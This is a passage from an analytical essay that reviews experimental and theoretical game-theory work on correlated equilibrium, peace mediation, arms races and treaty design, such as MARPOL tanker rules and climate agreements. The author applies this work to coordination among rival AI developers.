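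If doubt is the main cause, obedience should depend partly on experience. In the Pittsburgh experiment, subjects were more likely to obey if they had done well by obeying in earlier rounds, though this explained only a little of the variation.

### Messages from a spinner and from a leader

People may follow a message even when no carefully designed device generates it. In *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, McAdams and Nadler (2003) examined whether law can influence people just by pointing to one outcome, apart from its penalties and moral authority. They ran a game of chicken with 103 undergraduates, eight of whom served only as message-givers. If both players yielded, each got $1. If only one yielded, that player got nothing and the other got $2. If neither yielded, each lost $1. Subjects played about nine rounds and never met the same opponent twice.

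A control group played without messages. In a second group, the experimenter spun a spinner in full view before each round, and it pointed to one of the two pure equilibria. In the other two groups, a "leader" wrote the message on a blackboard. Leaders were chosen by drawing tickets in one group and by the best scores on a quiz about a recent state primary election in the other. The experimenters secretly gave the leaders messages that matched the spinner's, and told every group that it was free to ignore the messages.

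In the control group, 51% of choices matched what the message would have recommended. Compliance was 65% with the spinner, 74% with the randomly chosen leader and 76% with the leader chosen by merit, all significantly higher than the control rate. The spinner, which everyone knew to be random, thus produced more than half of the increase seen with either leader. Compliance was significantly higher with the leader chosen by merit than with the spinner (p = 0.043), but the random leader did not differ significantly from the spinner (p = 0.129) or from the leader chosen by merit. These p-values probably overstate the certainty, because each condition ran in only two sessions and the tests accounted for repeated choices by the same person but not for subjects in a session influencing each other.

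In each round the message favored one player, and the other could expect to earn nothing if both complied. Yet the messages raised compliance about as much among players told to yield as among those told to stand firm. Afterward, subjects rated an opponent's choice as fairer if it matched the message, even when the message came from the spinner. They particularly resented opponents who stood firm after being told to yield.

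McAdams and Nadler also describe earlier experiments with games closer to the restrain/race example. Bohnet and Cooter used a game like the stag hunt, in which many groups failed to reach the better equilibrium. They then added 20 cents to the payoff for the worse action and a 10% chance of a 200-cent "punishment" for choosing it, which left the average payoff unchanged. Significantly more people chose the better action. McAdams and Nadler point out that the effective payoffs may still have changed, because cautious subjects may have feared the penalty more than its average cost warranted.

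Tyran and Feld had groups of three decide whether to contribute to a common fund. Keeping the money always paid more than contributing, as in a prisoner's dilemma, even with a small deduction for non-contributors. When a group voted for the deduction, its members contributed three times as much as when the experimenters imposed it or when there was none. This seems to contradict the theory that a signal cannot produce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. McAdams and Nadler suggest that some people want to contribute if others do, which makes their game a stag hunt. They can then infer from a vote for the deduction that others probably intend to contribute. If this explanation is right, the money at stake doesn't fully determine which game people are playing.

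### Advice that favors one side

The loser in McAdams and Nadler's game gave up only a dollar or two. Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal (2018), in *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations*, varied how much worse the loser did. Their 288 subjects, mostly students at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul, each played one of six versions of a game in which both players got nothing unless they chose different actions. If they did, one action brought a larger prize than the other, and the computer chose at random which player to recommend that action to.

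| Prizes (in Turkish lira) | Obeyed when recommended the smaller prize | Obeyed when recommended the larger prize |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 and 7 | 84% | 92% |
| 13 and 7 | 79% | 87% |
| 10 and 4 | 67% | 94% |
| 7 and 1 | 58% | 91% |
| 10 and 1 | 47% | 87% |
| 13 and 1 | 41% | 92% |

Subjects obeyed an unfavorable recommendation less often when the gap between the prizes was larger and when the smaller prize was worth less. Anbarcı and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of getting less than the other player, which leads some people to prefer that both get nothing.

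Another possibility is that disobedient subjects were betting that the favored player would make a mistake. In the game with prizes of 10 and 1, favored players failed to take the larger prize 13% of the time. An unfavored player who tried for it against the recommendation therefore averaged 1.3, compared with 0.87 for obeying. But in a later block of rounds, one player in each pair could decide whether the pair would receive recommendations. When pairs in this game asked for them, favored players obeyed 98% of the time, so disobeying earned an unfavored player only about 0.2 on average, yet half of the unfavored players still disobeyed. Envy or a sense of unfairness therefore probably explains much of the disobedience.

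The lottery gave both players the same chance of the larger prize, but the losers still did not accept the result. Anbarcı and colleagues cite work by Kurz and co-authors in which making the lottery unequal had little effect on whether people followed recommendations. People seem to judge a recommendation mainly by what it gives them once the lottery has been drawn. Even so, players asked for recommendations 78% of the time when they had the choice, with no systematic difference between the games.

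### Wording and repeated partners

In theory, the form of a signal makes no difference as long as everyone reads it the same way. Duffy, Lai and Lim (2016), in *Coordination via correlation*, tested this with 214 students in Hong Kong. Two players earned something only if they chose the same action, X or Y. If both chose X, one earned 9 and the other 3, and if both chose Y, the payoffs were reversed. Before each of 60 rounds, the computer made a random announcement to both players, except in a control group. Some subjects saw the name of an action, and others saw one of two meaningless symbols. Some played with changing partners from a small group, while others kept the same partner throughout. The table gives the share of rounds in which players coordinated.

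| Announcement | Changing opponents | Changing opponents, last ten rounds | Fixed partner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name of an action | 91% | 99% | 86% |
| Symbol | 58% | 67% | 92% |
| None | 55% | 60% | 87% |

When opponents changed, announcements that named an action led to almost perfect coordination by the end, although the experimenters had not called them recommendations or suggested using them. Announcing a symbol did not lead to significantly more coordination than making no announcement. Some groups did work out a code, but the codes differed between groups. In the last ten rounds, one group coordinated every time and another only a third of the time. Because the symbols were ambiguous, players had to agree on what they meant as well as coordinate their actions.

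With a fixed partner, the announcements made no significant difference, though with only eight or nine pairs in each condition the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Many pairs ignored the computer's announcements and took turns getting the larger payoff, which gave them the same average payoff as following the announcements would have. A shared history can therefore replace a mediator, at least where the same prize comes up repeatedly, but developers can't take turns in a race that one of them may win for good.

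### Students as mediators

In *(Re-) Inventing the Traffic Light*, Anufriev, Duffy and colleagues (2024) reversed the usual roles by having 100 students at the University of California, Irvine, design the device while robots played the games. Each student colored the two halves of 24 balls red or blue. The computer would draw a ball, split it and give each robot one half as its recommendation. A robot followed its recommendation only if doing so was in its own interest. A design earned nothing if any robot refused a recommendation, and otherwise it earned the average payoff of the worse-off robot. Students had five attempts at each of five games, with feedback after each.

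In a game like the one played in Hong Kong, where an even lottery between the two equilibria is best, 79% of participants found the best design. In two versions of chicken, only 18% and 30% did, although 93% and 96% found some design that the robots would obey. Participants in these games were typically too cautious, recommending mutual yielding less often than they could have.

Only 37% of the students succeeded in the prisoner's dilemma, where the only workable device always tells both players to defect. The others kept recommending cooperation, many of them even on their last attempt. Cooperation would have earned each robot 5 instead of 4, but no robot would follow that recommendation. The instructions had explained how the robots reasoned, so the students couldn't have been counting on the players' good nature. Anufriev and colleagues suggest that the students failed to separate their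 own cooperative outlook from the robots' incentives. A committee drafting a call for restraint could easily make the same mistake if the developers it addresses are in a prisoner's dilemma.

Fiala reports an online experiment in which subjects followed a mediator's recommendations less often when individual and group interests conflicted. Those who did follow them in those cases had largely misunderstood the policy behind the recommendations.

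### Human and AI players

Since people obey imperfectly, the exact obedience inequalities are a poor description of what they do. Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, relax them. In the notation used earlier, they require only that

Σ p(a, b) × [u(a, b) − u(a′, b)] ≥ −γ,

where γ is an allowance for error that can differ between players and between actions. Many distributions satisfy this condition, and the model picks the one that spreads probability most evenly. If every γ is zero, the prediction is an ordinary correlated equilibrium.

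Zhao and colleagues compared this model with quantal response equilibrium, an older model in which players choose better actions more often but independently of each other. They measured the gap between predicted and observed play, where zero is a perfect match. For people playing twelve simple games, the average gap was 0.004 under the new model and 0.009 under the old. They also collected 201,600 decisions in the same games from six versions of OpenAI's GPT-5. When AI played AI, the gaps were 0.235 and 0.243, so both models described AI play much less accurately than human play.

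The new model's better fit is weak evidence in its favor. Each game has only three independent frequencies to explain, and the model has four adjustable allowances, which Zhao and colleagues fitted to the same data they used to judge it. The older model did better on the mixed human–AI games, but no person played against an AI in them. Zhao and colleagues combined separate human and AI choices, which made the two sides independent by construction. More importantly, nobody sent the players any recommendations, so the results don't show whether AI systems would obey a mediator.

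### From students to states and firms

The subjects in Pittsburgh and Hong Kong earned about $15 each. Governments and large companies have far more at stake and can pay experts to work out their best response, so they should make fewer simple mistakes. But even for the students, the main problem was probably doubt about the other player rather than simple mistakes, and I expect that doubt to be worse outside the laboratory. The experimenters told subjects the payoffs and usually the odds, and subjects had little reason to suspect that the computer's recommendations were biased. Rival developers have to guess each other's payoffs, and each may suspect that the mediator favors the other. They may also get recommendations from several mediators at once.

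Larger stakes could make players more or less willing to follow recommendations that lead to unequal outcomes. Subjects in Istanbul disobeyed most when it cost them one lira and much less when it cost seven. A government with a lot to lose from a collision might therefore accept an unfavorable recommendation that a student would reject out of annoyance. But larger stakes would also widen the gap between winner and loser, and a government may fear that a rival will use its lead against it, a risk the students did not face.

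Comparisons within an experiment are likely to carry over better than the percentages. It seems safe to expect that plain wording will work better than vague wording when the parties have no common history, and that people will learn to ignore advice that is not an equilibrium. But whether restraint is worthwhile depends on how often people obey. Suppose each developer in the stag hunt expected the other to follow a public recommendation to restrain 73% of the time, the rate for good recommendations in Pittsburgh. The expected payoff would be 2.92 from restraint and 2.73 from racing, so both should restrain. If the payoff from racing alone were 3.5 instead of 3, each would need to be 80% confident that the other would restrain, so both would race.

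## Peace mediators who can only recommend

Unlike the players in chicken, who knew each other's payoffs, governments in a dispute often don't know how strong the other side is or how willing it is to fight. This uncertainty can cause a war that neither would have chosen if both had known the facts. A mediator could try to learn the truth from each side in private, but a government that expects a better deal if it looks strong has a reason to exaggerate to the mediator too.

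### Honest reports and obedient players

In the 1980s, Roger Myerson and Françoise Forges extended correlated equilibrium to players with private information. Each player first tells the mediator its type, meaning what it alone knows about itself. The mediator then draws a private recommendation for each player, using publicly known odds that depend on the reports. Players can lie to the mediator, disobey it, or both. The mediator's rule is a communication equilibrium if each player does best by being honest and obedient when the others are.

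Take one player of type t, and write π(s | t) for the probability it assigns to the others having types s. Let m(a, b | t, s) be the probability that the mediator recommends a to this player and b to the others after reports t and s. For every player, every type t, every report t′ it might make instead, and every plan δ for responding to recommendations, the rule must satisfy

Σ π(s | t) × m(a, b | t, s) × u(a, b, t, s) ≥ Σ π(s | t) × m(a, b | t′, s) × u(δ(a), b, t, s),

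where the sums run over a, b and s. The plan δ covers double deviations, in which a player lies to the mediator and then uses what it learns. For example, a strong country might claim to be weak, infer from the mediator's proposal that its rival is weak too, and attack. If each player has only one possible type, the condition reduces to the obedience inequalities for correlated equilibrium.

Myerson also showed that the mediator never needs a more complicated exchange than this. If a longer exchange would lead a player to distort the truth in some way, the mediator can ask for the truth and apply the same distortion itself.

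### A mediator who hides weakness

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) applies this idea to two parties that dispute a prize worth 1. Each party is strong with probability q and otherwise weak, and only that party knows which it is. War shrinks the prize to θ. Equally matched parties expect θ/2 each from war, while a strong party facing a weak one expects pθ, which is more than half the original prize. A mediator can propose a division, but war follows unless both accept.

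*Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) provides a numerical example from an experiment. War destroys 30% of the prize, a strong party always beats a weak one, and each type is equally likely. War therefore gives equally matched parties 0.35 of the prize each, while a strong party facing a weak one gets 0.7 and the weak party gets nothing.

If the parties knew each other's types, they would never need to fight. Equals could take half each, and a strong party could take 0.7 and leave a weak one 0.3. But suppose a mediator asks the parties for their types and always proposes these divisions. A weak party averages 0.4 if it tells the truth and 0.6 if it claims to be strong, so everyone claims to be strong and the mediator learns nothing. If the mediator then proposes half each, any strong party will refuse, because it expects 0.525 from war when it knows nothing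 about its opponent.

The mediator therefore has to make bluffing risky, which it does by sometimes walking out when both parties claim to be strong. In the model, walking out leads to war, and a weak party that bluffed gets nothing from that war. The table compares three kinds of third party that use this threat. The first reveals each party's type through its proposals, the second sometimes conceals it, and the third is an arbitrator who can enforce a settlement once the parties have agreed to arbitration.

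| Reports | Open mediator | Concealing mediator | Arbitrator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both weak | Half each | Half each | Half each |
| One strong, one weak | 0.7 to the strong party | 0.7 to the strong party (5/8 of the time) or half each (3/8) | 0.625 to the strong party |
| Both strong | Half each (1/5) or walks out (4/5) | Half each (1/2) or walks out (1/2) | Half each (1/2) or walks out (1/2) |
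| Chance of peace | 80% | 87.5% | 87.5% |

The open mediator has to walk out often because a successful bluff against a weak opponent always brings 0.7. The concealing mediator sometimes gives a weak party half the prize against a strong one, which makes honesty more attractive. A weak party then averages 0.4375 whether it tells the truth or bluffs, even though the mediator walks out only half the time.

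A strong party accepts half because it can't tell whether its opponent is weak or strong. Given an offer of half, the opponent is weak with probability 3/7 and strong with probability 4/7, so war is worth 3/7 × 0.7 + 4/7 × 0.35 = 0.5, the same as the offer. If the mediator revealed that the opponent was weak, the strong party would fight, because war would then be worth 0.7.

This also explains why the arbitrator does no better. The arbitrator gives a strong party 0.625 against a weak one, which the strong party would refuse if it could, because by then it knows its opponent is weak. The mediator offers it 0.7 with probability 5/8 and 0.5 with probability 3/8, which also averages 0.625, and it accepts either offer voluntarily. Both create the same incentives to report honestly, and both must let some wars happen to deter bluffing. Hörner and colleagues prove that the two are equally effective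 for all values of q, θ and p in their model.

In the example, concealment helps only if between 40% and 57% of parties are strong. Above that range, strong parties fear each other enough to accept half the prize without a mediator. Below it, a strong party offered half would refuse, because its opponent would be too likely to be weak. In that case, the two sides can do as well by talking directly, with a public lottery to decide when talks fail. If a third of parties are strong, the chance of peace is 78% either way. Mediation is also better than direct talk when war is more destructive, which here means that it destroys between a third and a half of the prize. The mediator then sometimes gives two weak parties unequal shares, so that a strong party posing as weak can't be sure that its opponent is weak. These comparisons cover only one or two rounds of direct talk, and longer conversations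 might do better.

Concealment requires private meetings, as in Henry Kissinger's shuttle diplomacy in the Middle East in the 1970s. A body that must disclose everything the parties tell it cannot use this method. The World Trade Organization's dispute procedure, for example, requires full transparency between the parties.

### Will the mediator really walk out?

Hörner and colleagues' result does not settle the dispute over whether institutions need state power behind them, though they present it that way, because the mediator needs a kind of commitment that may be hard to achieve. Once both parties have claimed to be strong, an equal split would give each of them 0.5 instead of 0.35, so both would accept it. A mediator who wants peace will be tempted to propose it. If the parties expect this, weak ones will claim to be strong.

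Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, had already objected to such models because they require a mediator to let a war happen after learning enough to prevent it. Hörner and colleagues respond that mediators and disputants often recognize the value of being able to quit, and Casella and colleagues point out that professional mediators have reputations to protect. But Hörner and colleagues accept that a mediator who can't commit to quitting may do no better than the disputants talking directly. An arbitrator who couldn't make this commitment would do worse still, because the parties would never agree to arbitration.

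Concealment is also fragile in practice. In the experiment, 72 people, mostly students at Columbia and Barnard, played the game with the numbers above. Weak players admitted their weakness 31% of the time when talking directly to their opponents and 57% of the time to a computer that followed the concealing mediator's rule. But players reached peace about as often with the computer (55% of games) as without it (57%). Honest strong players rejected more than a third of the equal splits they were offered.

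In theory, strong players should have rejected every offer of half the prize. If everyone tells the truth, a strong party is indifferent between accepting half and going to war. Any lying makes it more likely that a party offered half faces a weak opponent, so war becomes the better choice. A more cautious mediator could tolerate some lying. Suppose it conceals a weak party's type only a quarter of the time, and walks out on 60% of pairs who both claim to be strong. The chance of peace falls to 85% in theory, but a strong party offered half now expects only about 0.485 of the prize from war. It will therefore still accept half as long as no more than a third of weak parties bluff. Even this margin might have been too small in the experiment, where 43% of weak players did not admit their weakness.

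### Does a mediator need information of its own?

Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, reach almost the opposite conclusion about mediators. They study disputes in which each side knows its own cost of war but not the other's. In their example, country 1 wins a war with probability p and demands a share of a territory worth 1. The cost of war is 0.1 for country 1 and, with equal probability, either 0.1 or 0.5 for country 2. Country 2 always accepts a demand of p + 0.1, but it accepts p + 0.5 only if its cost is high. The larger demand gives country 1 an average of ½(p − 0.1) + ½(p + 0.5) = p + 0.2, so it makes that demand despite the 50% chance of war.

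A mediator can't reduce this risk by asking country 2 about its cost. Country 2 will claim a low cost whatever the truth if its answer could influence country 1, so country 1 can't learn anything from the answer. Fey and Ramsay prove that in any such dispute, as long as each side can reject a settlement and fight, a mediator who knows only what the parties say can achieve only what they could achieve by talking directly.

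The two results differ because the parties hide different things in each. Learning that an opponent is weak makes war more attractive, so a mediator can help by hiding that weakness. Learning that an opponent dislikes war doesn't change what a country would get by fighting, so a mediator proposing a settlement has no reason to hide it. Rival AI developers may be hiding either kind of information, since a lead in capability is more like military strength and a tolerance for risk is more like a low cost of war.

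Fey and Ramsay also offer evidence that mediators need outside information. They reanalyzed data on 688 disputes between 1937 and 1984 and found that mediators who only passed information between the parties had no significant effect on whether disputes ended. They also cite the political scientist Burcu Savun, who estimated the chance of success at 40% for mediators with a lot of independent information and about 1% for those with none. However, Savun measured information by a mediator's embassies, trade and alliances with the disputants. Mediators with such ties probably also have more power to reward or pressure the disputants, so information may not explain the whole difference.

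Mediators might help in another way if the parties are still working out what a settlement is worth to them. In *Shuttle Diplomacy*, Gottardi and Mezzetti (2024) show that repeated private meetings can in that case produce efficient agreements that a single round of mediation cannot.

A mediator who has outside information must still persuade the parties to believe it. Kydd argues that neutrality can make this harder. A neutral mediator who only wants peace will tell each side that the other is ready to fight, whether or not this is true, because the warning encourages concessions. A mediator who shares one side's interests would tell that side if its opponent were bluffing, so that side can believe the mediator's warnings.

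Kydd compares two cases. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, warned Argentina's rulers that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but they didn't believe a mediator who sympathized with Britain. In 1999 Russia, which was friendly to Serbia, warned Slobodan Milosevic that NATO might invade, and he accepted NATO's terms. The comparison is suggestive, but NATO had also been bombing Serbia for months by then. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues argue in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* that mediators from democracies can also be credible because a free press is more likely to expose them if they lie.

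Mediation could also change how many parties become strong. If talks make war less likely, a country may feel safer building weapons to improve its bargaining position. According to Casella and colleagues, Adam Meirowitz and co-authors studied this problem in the same model and found that only concealing mediation avoids encouraging countries to arm, which would eventually cause more conflict. The example suggests why. With an open mediator, a strong party averages 0.54 and a weak one 0.4, so strength is worth 0.14. Concealment cuts this to 0.0875 because weak parties sometimes get half the prize from strong ones. But this benefit depends on the same mechanism that failed to bring more peace in the laboratory.

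### How fear spreads, and how talk can stop it

So far, the parties have been fighting over a prize. In Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, two countries would nearly always both prefer that neither arm, but each is unsure of the other's intentions. Each country that arms pays a cost c, which only it knows. It gains μ if the other has not armed. A country that holds back gets 0 if the other does too, and loses d if the other arms. If it expects the other to arm with probability p, it will arm when

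c ≤ (1 − p)μ + pd.

Suppose each country's cost c is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, μ is 0.5 and d is 12. Only 5% of countries have a cost below 0.5 and are committed aggressors, which arm whatever they expect the other side to do. For the rest, the game is a stag hunt. But since there is at least a 5% chance that the other side will arm, any country with a cost below 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 12 = 1.075 will arm too. This raises the chance to about 11%, which leads countries with slightly higher costs to arm. The chance then rises to 17%, 25% and 34%, and by the tenth step every country arms.

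Making aggressors rarer does not prevent this as long as some remain. Whether it happens depends on the multiplier condition, F(c) × d ≥ c for every possible cost c, where F(c) is the probability that a country's cost is at most c. If the other 95% of countries all had costs above 5, for example, the process would stop immediately, since a 5% risk is not enough to make any of them arm. Fear spreads to every country only if, at each cost level, enough countries arm to make those with slightly higher costs arm too.

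It also requires both sides to be uncertain. If one country's cost became public and was above 1.075, that country could safely hold back, and so could the other unless it was a committed aggressor. Both could then hold back about 85% of the time.

Talk can help even if neither side can prove anything. Countries that intend to arm have as much reason to sound peaceful as those that don't. The same problem in the stag hunt led Aumann to question whether promises mean anything in that game (see "AI summits, declarations and public calls to slow down"). Baliga and Sjöström still found an equilibrium in which messages are informative. Each country says "Dove" or "Hawk" before deciding whether to arm. Solving their equations for the example gives three groups.

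| Group | Cost of arming | Share | Message | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very tough | Below 2.1 | 21% | "Dove" | Always arms |
| Fairly tough | 2.1 to 3.6 | 15% | "Hawk" | Holds back only if the other also says "Hawk" |
| Normal | Above 3.6 | 64% | "Dove" | Holds back only if the other also says "Dove" |

Very tough countries say "Dove" because they want to arm against an opponent that holds back. Normal countries say it because most others are normal, and two normal countries can then avoid an arms race. Fairly tough countries care most about matching what the other side does. By saying "Hawk", they give up most chances of peace but are never caught unarmed. Because they don't say "Dove", there is a gap in arming costs between the very tough and normal countries that do, and this gap stops fear from spreading from one group to the other.

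In the example, talk reduces the chance that both countries arm from 100% to 30%. Both hold back 43% of the time, and in the other 27% a very tough country arms while a normal one holds back. If μ is 0.05, so that one country in 200 is a committed aggressor, both hold back 71% of the time and both arm 8% of the time. As μ approaches zero, the chance that both hold back approaches 100%. But normal countries always run some risk of exploitation, because aggressors won't identify themselves. There is also a babbling equilibrium, in which all countries arm as before.

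This result doesn't apply when striking first brings a large advantage, because the game is then more likely to be a prisoner's dilemma.

### Replacing the mediator with a protocol

If the parties can't find a mediator they both trust but only need a public lottery, they can run one themselves. Each names a number between 0 and 1, and they add the two and keep only the part after the decimal point. They must name the numbers simultaneously, or the second party could choose its number to get the result it wants. If either party chooses at random, the result is random, whatever the other does. Fey and Ramsay use this method in their proof, in which the parties announce their costs along with the numbers and then carry out whatever the mediator would have recommended.

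Private recommendations are harder to replace with talk. Two players who only talk to each other both hear everything, so they can't reproduce the three cards in chicken. In 1992 Imre Bárány showed that four or more players can reproduce private recommendations if each pair can talk privately and players can later prove what others told them. Roughly, some players draw the recommendations in code without knowing what the code means, and each player hears their own recommendation from more than one source, so that a single cheat can't alter it unnoticed. Forges extended this approach to players with private information, again for groups of at least four.

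Ehud Lehrer and Sylvain Sorin kept a mediator but reduced its role to a fixed calculation and one public announcement. For the three cards, A and B could each privately send the mediator a random number from 1 to 3 and a secret key, either "same" or "reverse". The sum of the numbers determines the card. The mediator then announces both recommendations, swapping "yield" and "stand firm" for any player whose key was "reverse", so each player can decode only its own recommendation. The mediator needs no dice, but the players must still trust it to keep their keys secret and calculate correctly.

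Cryptography can remove the need for a mediator even with two players, as Yevgeniy Dodis, Shai Halevi and Tal Rabin showed in 2000. One player encrypts and shuffles the possible cards, the other picks one without being able to read it, and they unlock it so that each sees only its own half. The method works only if neither can break the encryption and each can prove it followed the steps. One player may learn its recommendation first and quit, so the other also needs a way to punish it. In chicken, the other can stand firm, which leaves the quitter with a payoff of at most 3.

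In principle, a similar program could replace the concealing peace mediator. It would take both sides' reports in encrypted form and follow the published odds, and it would have no desire for peace that might keep it from ending the talks. But it couldn't stop the parties from talking again afterward. When the program ends the talks, each side learns that the other also claimed to be strong, and both would now prefer half the prize to war. If they expect to reach that settlement on their own, weak parties will bluff to the program just as they would to a mediator who was unwilling to end the talks.

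## Oil tanker rules and climate thresholds

Governments that negotiate a treaty choose what it will regulate, and that choice can change which game they are playing, whereas a peace mediator takes the dispute as given. One treaty on pollution from oil tankers, for example, regulated the same ships in two ways, and only one of those ways worked well.

### Discharge limits and ballast tanks

An empty tanker needs ballast, usually seawater, to stay stable. Until the 1950s, crews filled some of the cargo tanks with ballast after each delivery and washed out the others with more seawater. Oil that had stuck to the tank walls mixed with the water, and captains pumped the mixture overboard before they reached port. According to political scientist Ronald Mitchell's *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (1995), only about 0.4% of a cargo stuck to the tanks. But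 that came to 400 tons per voyage for an average tanker, and the world's tankers dumped a million tons or more a year, about twice as much oil as accidents spilled. The countries that wanted to stop this had little power to do so, and countries with large shipping industries weren't very interested.

Governments first tried to limit the discharges themselves. The International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships (MARPOL), a 1970s treaty, still contains such limits. Within 50 miles of a coast, a discharge must leave no visible trace of oil. Farther out, a tanker may release up to 60 liters of oil per mile, and no more than 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity over a whole voyage. If every captain obeyed, tankers would cause almost no oil pollution. But to enforce the coastal and per-mile limits, planes or naval ships have to catch a tanker while it is discharging, and only the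 country where the ship is registered can prosecute a breach of the per-mile limit. The whole-voyage limit is easier to check, since a tanker that arrives to load oil with clean tanks has almost certainly dumped the residue. However, that check depends on inspectors in the oil-exporting countries.

MARPOL also requires tankers to have segregated ballast tanks, crude oil washing systems, or both, depending on their size and age. Segregated ballast tanks hold only seawater, so the ballast never touches oil. Crude oil washing systems clean the cargo tanks with oil instead of water. Large tankers built before 1980 needed one of these, and those built after 1982 need both. Inspectors in any port can see whether a ship has the equipment, and the port state can detain a ship that lacks it.

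Segregated tanks added $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, while careful handling of the waste oil could save $17,000 per voyage. Oil companies and most shipping states therefore preferred discharge limits. Yet Mitchell, in *Regime Design Matters*, found much higher compliance with the rule requiring segregated tanks. Both rules covered the same countries over the same period and gave shipowners strong economic reasons to cheat, so Mitchell attributes the difference to the design of the rules.

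### How port access created a tipping point

In *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good* (2015), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg describe the equipment rule as a tipping game, in which adopting the standard is worthwhile only if enough others adopt it. A port state can protect its coast by turning away tankers without segregated tanks. If only a few ports do this, a shipowner can trade elsewhere and save the $5 million, but a ship without the equipment loses most of its business once most ports do. Ports face a similar choice, because a port that imposes a ban loses a lot of trade when few tankers comply and very little when nearly all do.

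Barrett and Dannenberg say only that the tipping point is "a critical mass" of adopters, but a rough example suggests that it depends on the equipment's cost relative to the value of port access. Suppose that access to all the world's ports is worth $20 million to an owner over the life of a ship, and that each port's share of this value matches its share of trade. Equipment costing $5 million then pays for itself once ports with more than a quarter of the trade require it. If it cost $10 million, ports with more than half the trade would have to require it.

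A shipowner loses money when a port detains the ship, so the rule changes payoffs and is not pure equilibrium selection, even though no outside body enforces it. Mitchell (1994) wrote that the rules "coerced compliance by preventing most violations". The treaty acted as a selection device only in a narrower sense, by giving owners and ports a reason to expect that enough others would adopt the same standard.

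Power also helped bring that about. Shipping states accepted segregated tanks largely to avoid an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more. *Intentional Oil Pollution* (Mitchell 1993) describes how leadership on the issue passed from Britain, which was only moderately committed, to the United States, which was far more committed and influential.

Barrett and Dannenberg reported in 2015 that virtually all oil tankers met the standard, but restricting port access doesn't affect ships that don't need those ports. Fortune (2026) reports an estimate that 20% of tankers now belong to a "shadow fleet" that carries sanctioned or smuggled cargo and often ignores international pollution rules. Many of these ships lack valid MARPOL certificates for double hulls, according to The Ocean Foundation. With enough willing buyers and ports, ignoring the rules can be stable for one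 part of the industry while the rest complies. The equipment also didn't end deliberate pollution by other ships. In 2002 the OECD cited an estimate that illegal discharges from routine shipping operations still exceeded eight *Exxon Valdez* spills a year.

### Voluntary action, enforcement and coordination

In a 2016 presentation, *The Paris Agreement*, Barrett argued that the international system is very bad at enforcement and very good at coordination, and that climate negotiators keep relying on voluntary contributions instead. Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment on tipping games gives concrete payoffs for this comparison.

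Five countries each start with 5 and decide whether to contribute to a public good. Each contribution costs the contributor 5 and gives 2 to all five countries, including those that don't contribute. The table shows what one country gets. The rows for voluntary contributions and the technology standard come from the experiment, and the two penalties are added for comparison.

| Number of other countries contributing | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
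| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contribute | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Hold back, with no penalty | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| Hold back and pay a fine of 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Hold back and lose 1 in trade with each contributor | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Adopt a technology standard | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Do not adopt the standard | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Without a penalty, a country always gets 3 more by holding back, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. All five countries hold back, and each gets 5 instead of the 10 it could have had. A fine of 4 for holding back makes contributing the better choice whatever the others do, but someone has to be able to collect it.

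The technology standard costs 2 more than an ordinary contribution, so even universal adoption brings only 8. But countries that stay out get none of the benefit, and a country does better to adopt once three others have. In general, let b be the benefit each adopter brings to the other adopters, α the benefit it brings to those who stay out, c the basic cost and d the extra cost of the standard. If m other countries adopt, adopting is better when b(m + 1) − c − d > αm, which puts the tipping point at

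m = (c + d − b)/(b − α).

Here the tipping point is (5 + 2 − 2)/2 = 2.5. If outsiders got even half the benefit (α = 1), it would be 5. Each country has only four others, so the tipping point could not be reached and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again.

Barrett treats most emission cuts as a prisoner's dilemma because a country pays the full cost of cutting a ton of carbon dioxide, while the benefit is spread over the whole world and can't be withheld from anyone. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set national limits with no agreed means of enforcing them. The United States never ratified it, Canada withdrew and Japan stayed out of the second phase. In *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start*, Barrett also says that a country may be unwilling to cut emissions without assurance that others will do the same, which is closer to the problem in the stag hunt.

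The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, bans trade in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) between members and non-members, so a country that stays out loses more trade as more countries join. CFCs are also greenhouse gases, and Barrett cites an estimate that the protocol cut greenhouse gas emissions by four to five times as much as the Kyoto Protocol aimed to.

In the trade row of the table, joining is better only when all four other countries have joined. Full cooperation still brings 10, because the restrictions do no harm if every country joins, but everyone holding back is also stable. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, likewise conclude that linking trade to a public good creates a coordination game at best. Members must also be willing to give up trade with countries that stay out, and Barrett (2008), in *Climate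 treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warned that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy.

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries pledge their own emission cuts and review each other's progress. Barrett and Dannenberg also ran an experiment on pledges and reviews. According to Barrett's presentation, reviews led groups to set higher targets and, indirectly, to pledge more, but not to contribute more.

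### Why groups choose the harder game

Barrett and Dannenberg's tipping experiment tested whether people see the advantage of a coordination game. In Magdeburg, Germany, 300 students played in groups of five for 20 rounds. In 40 of the 60 groups, players voted before every fifth round on whether to play the prisoner's dilemma or a tipping game, and everyone saw how the others voted.

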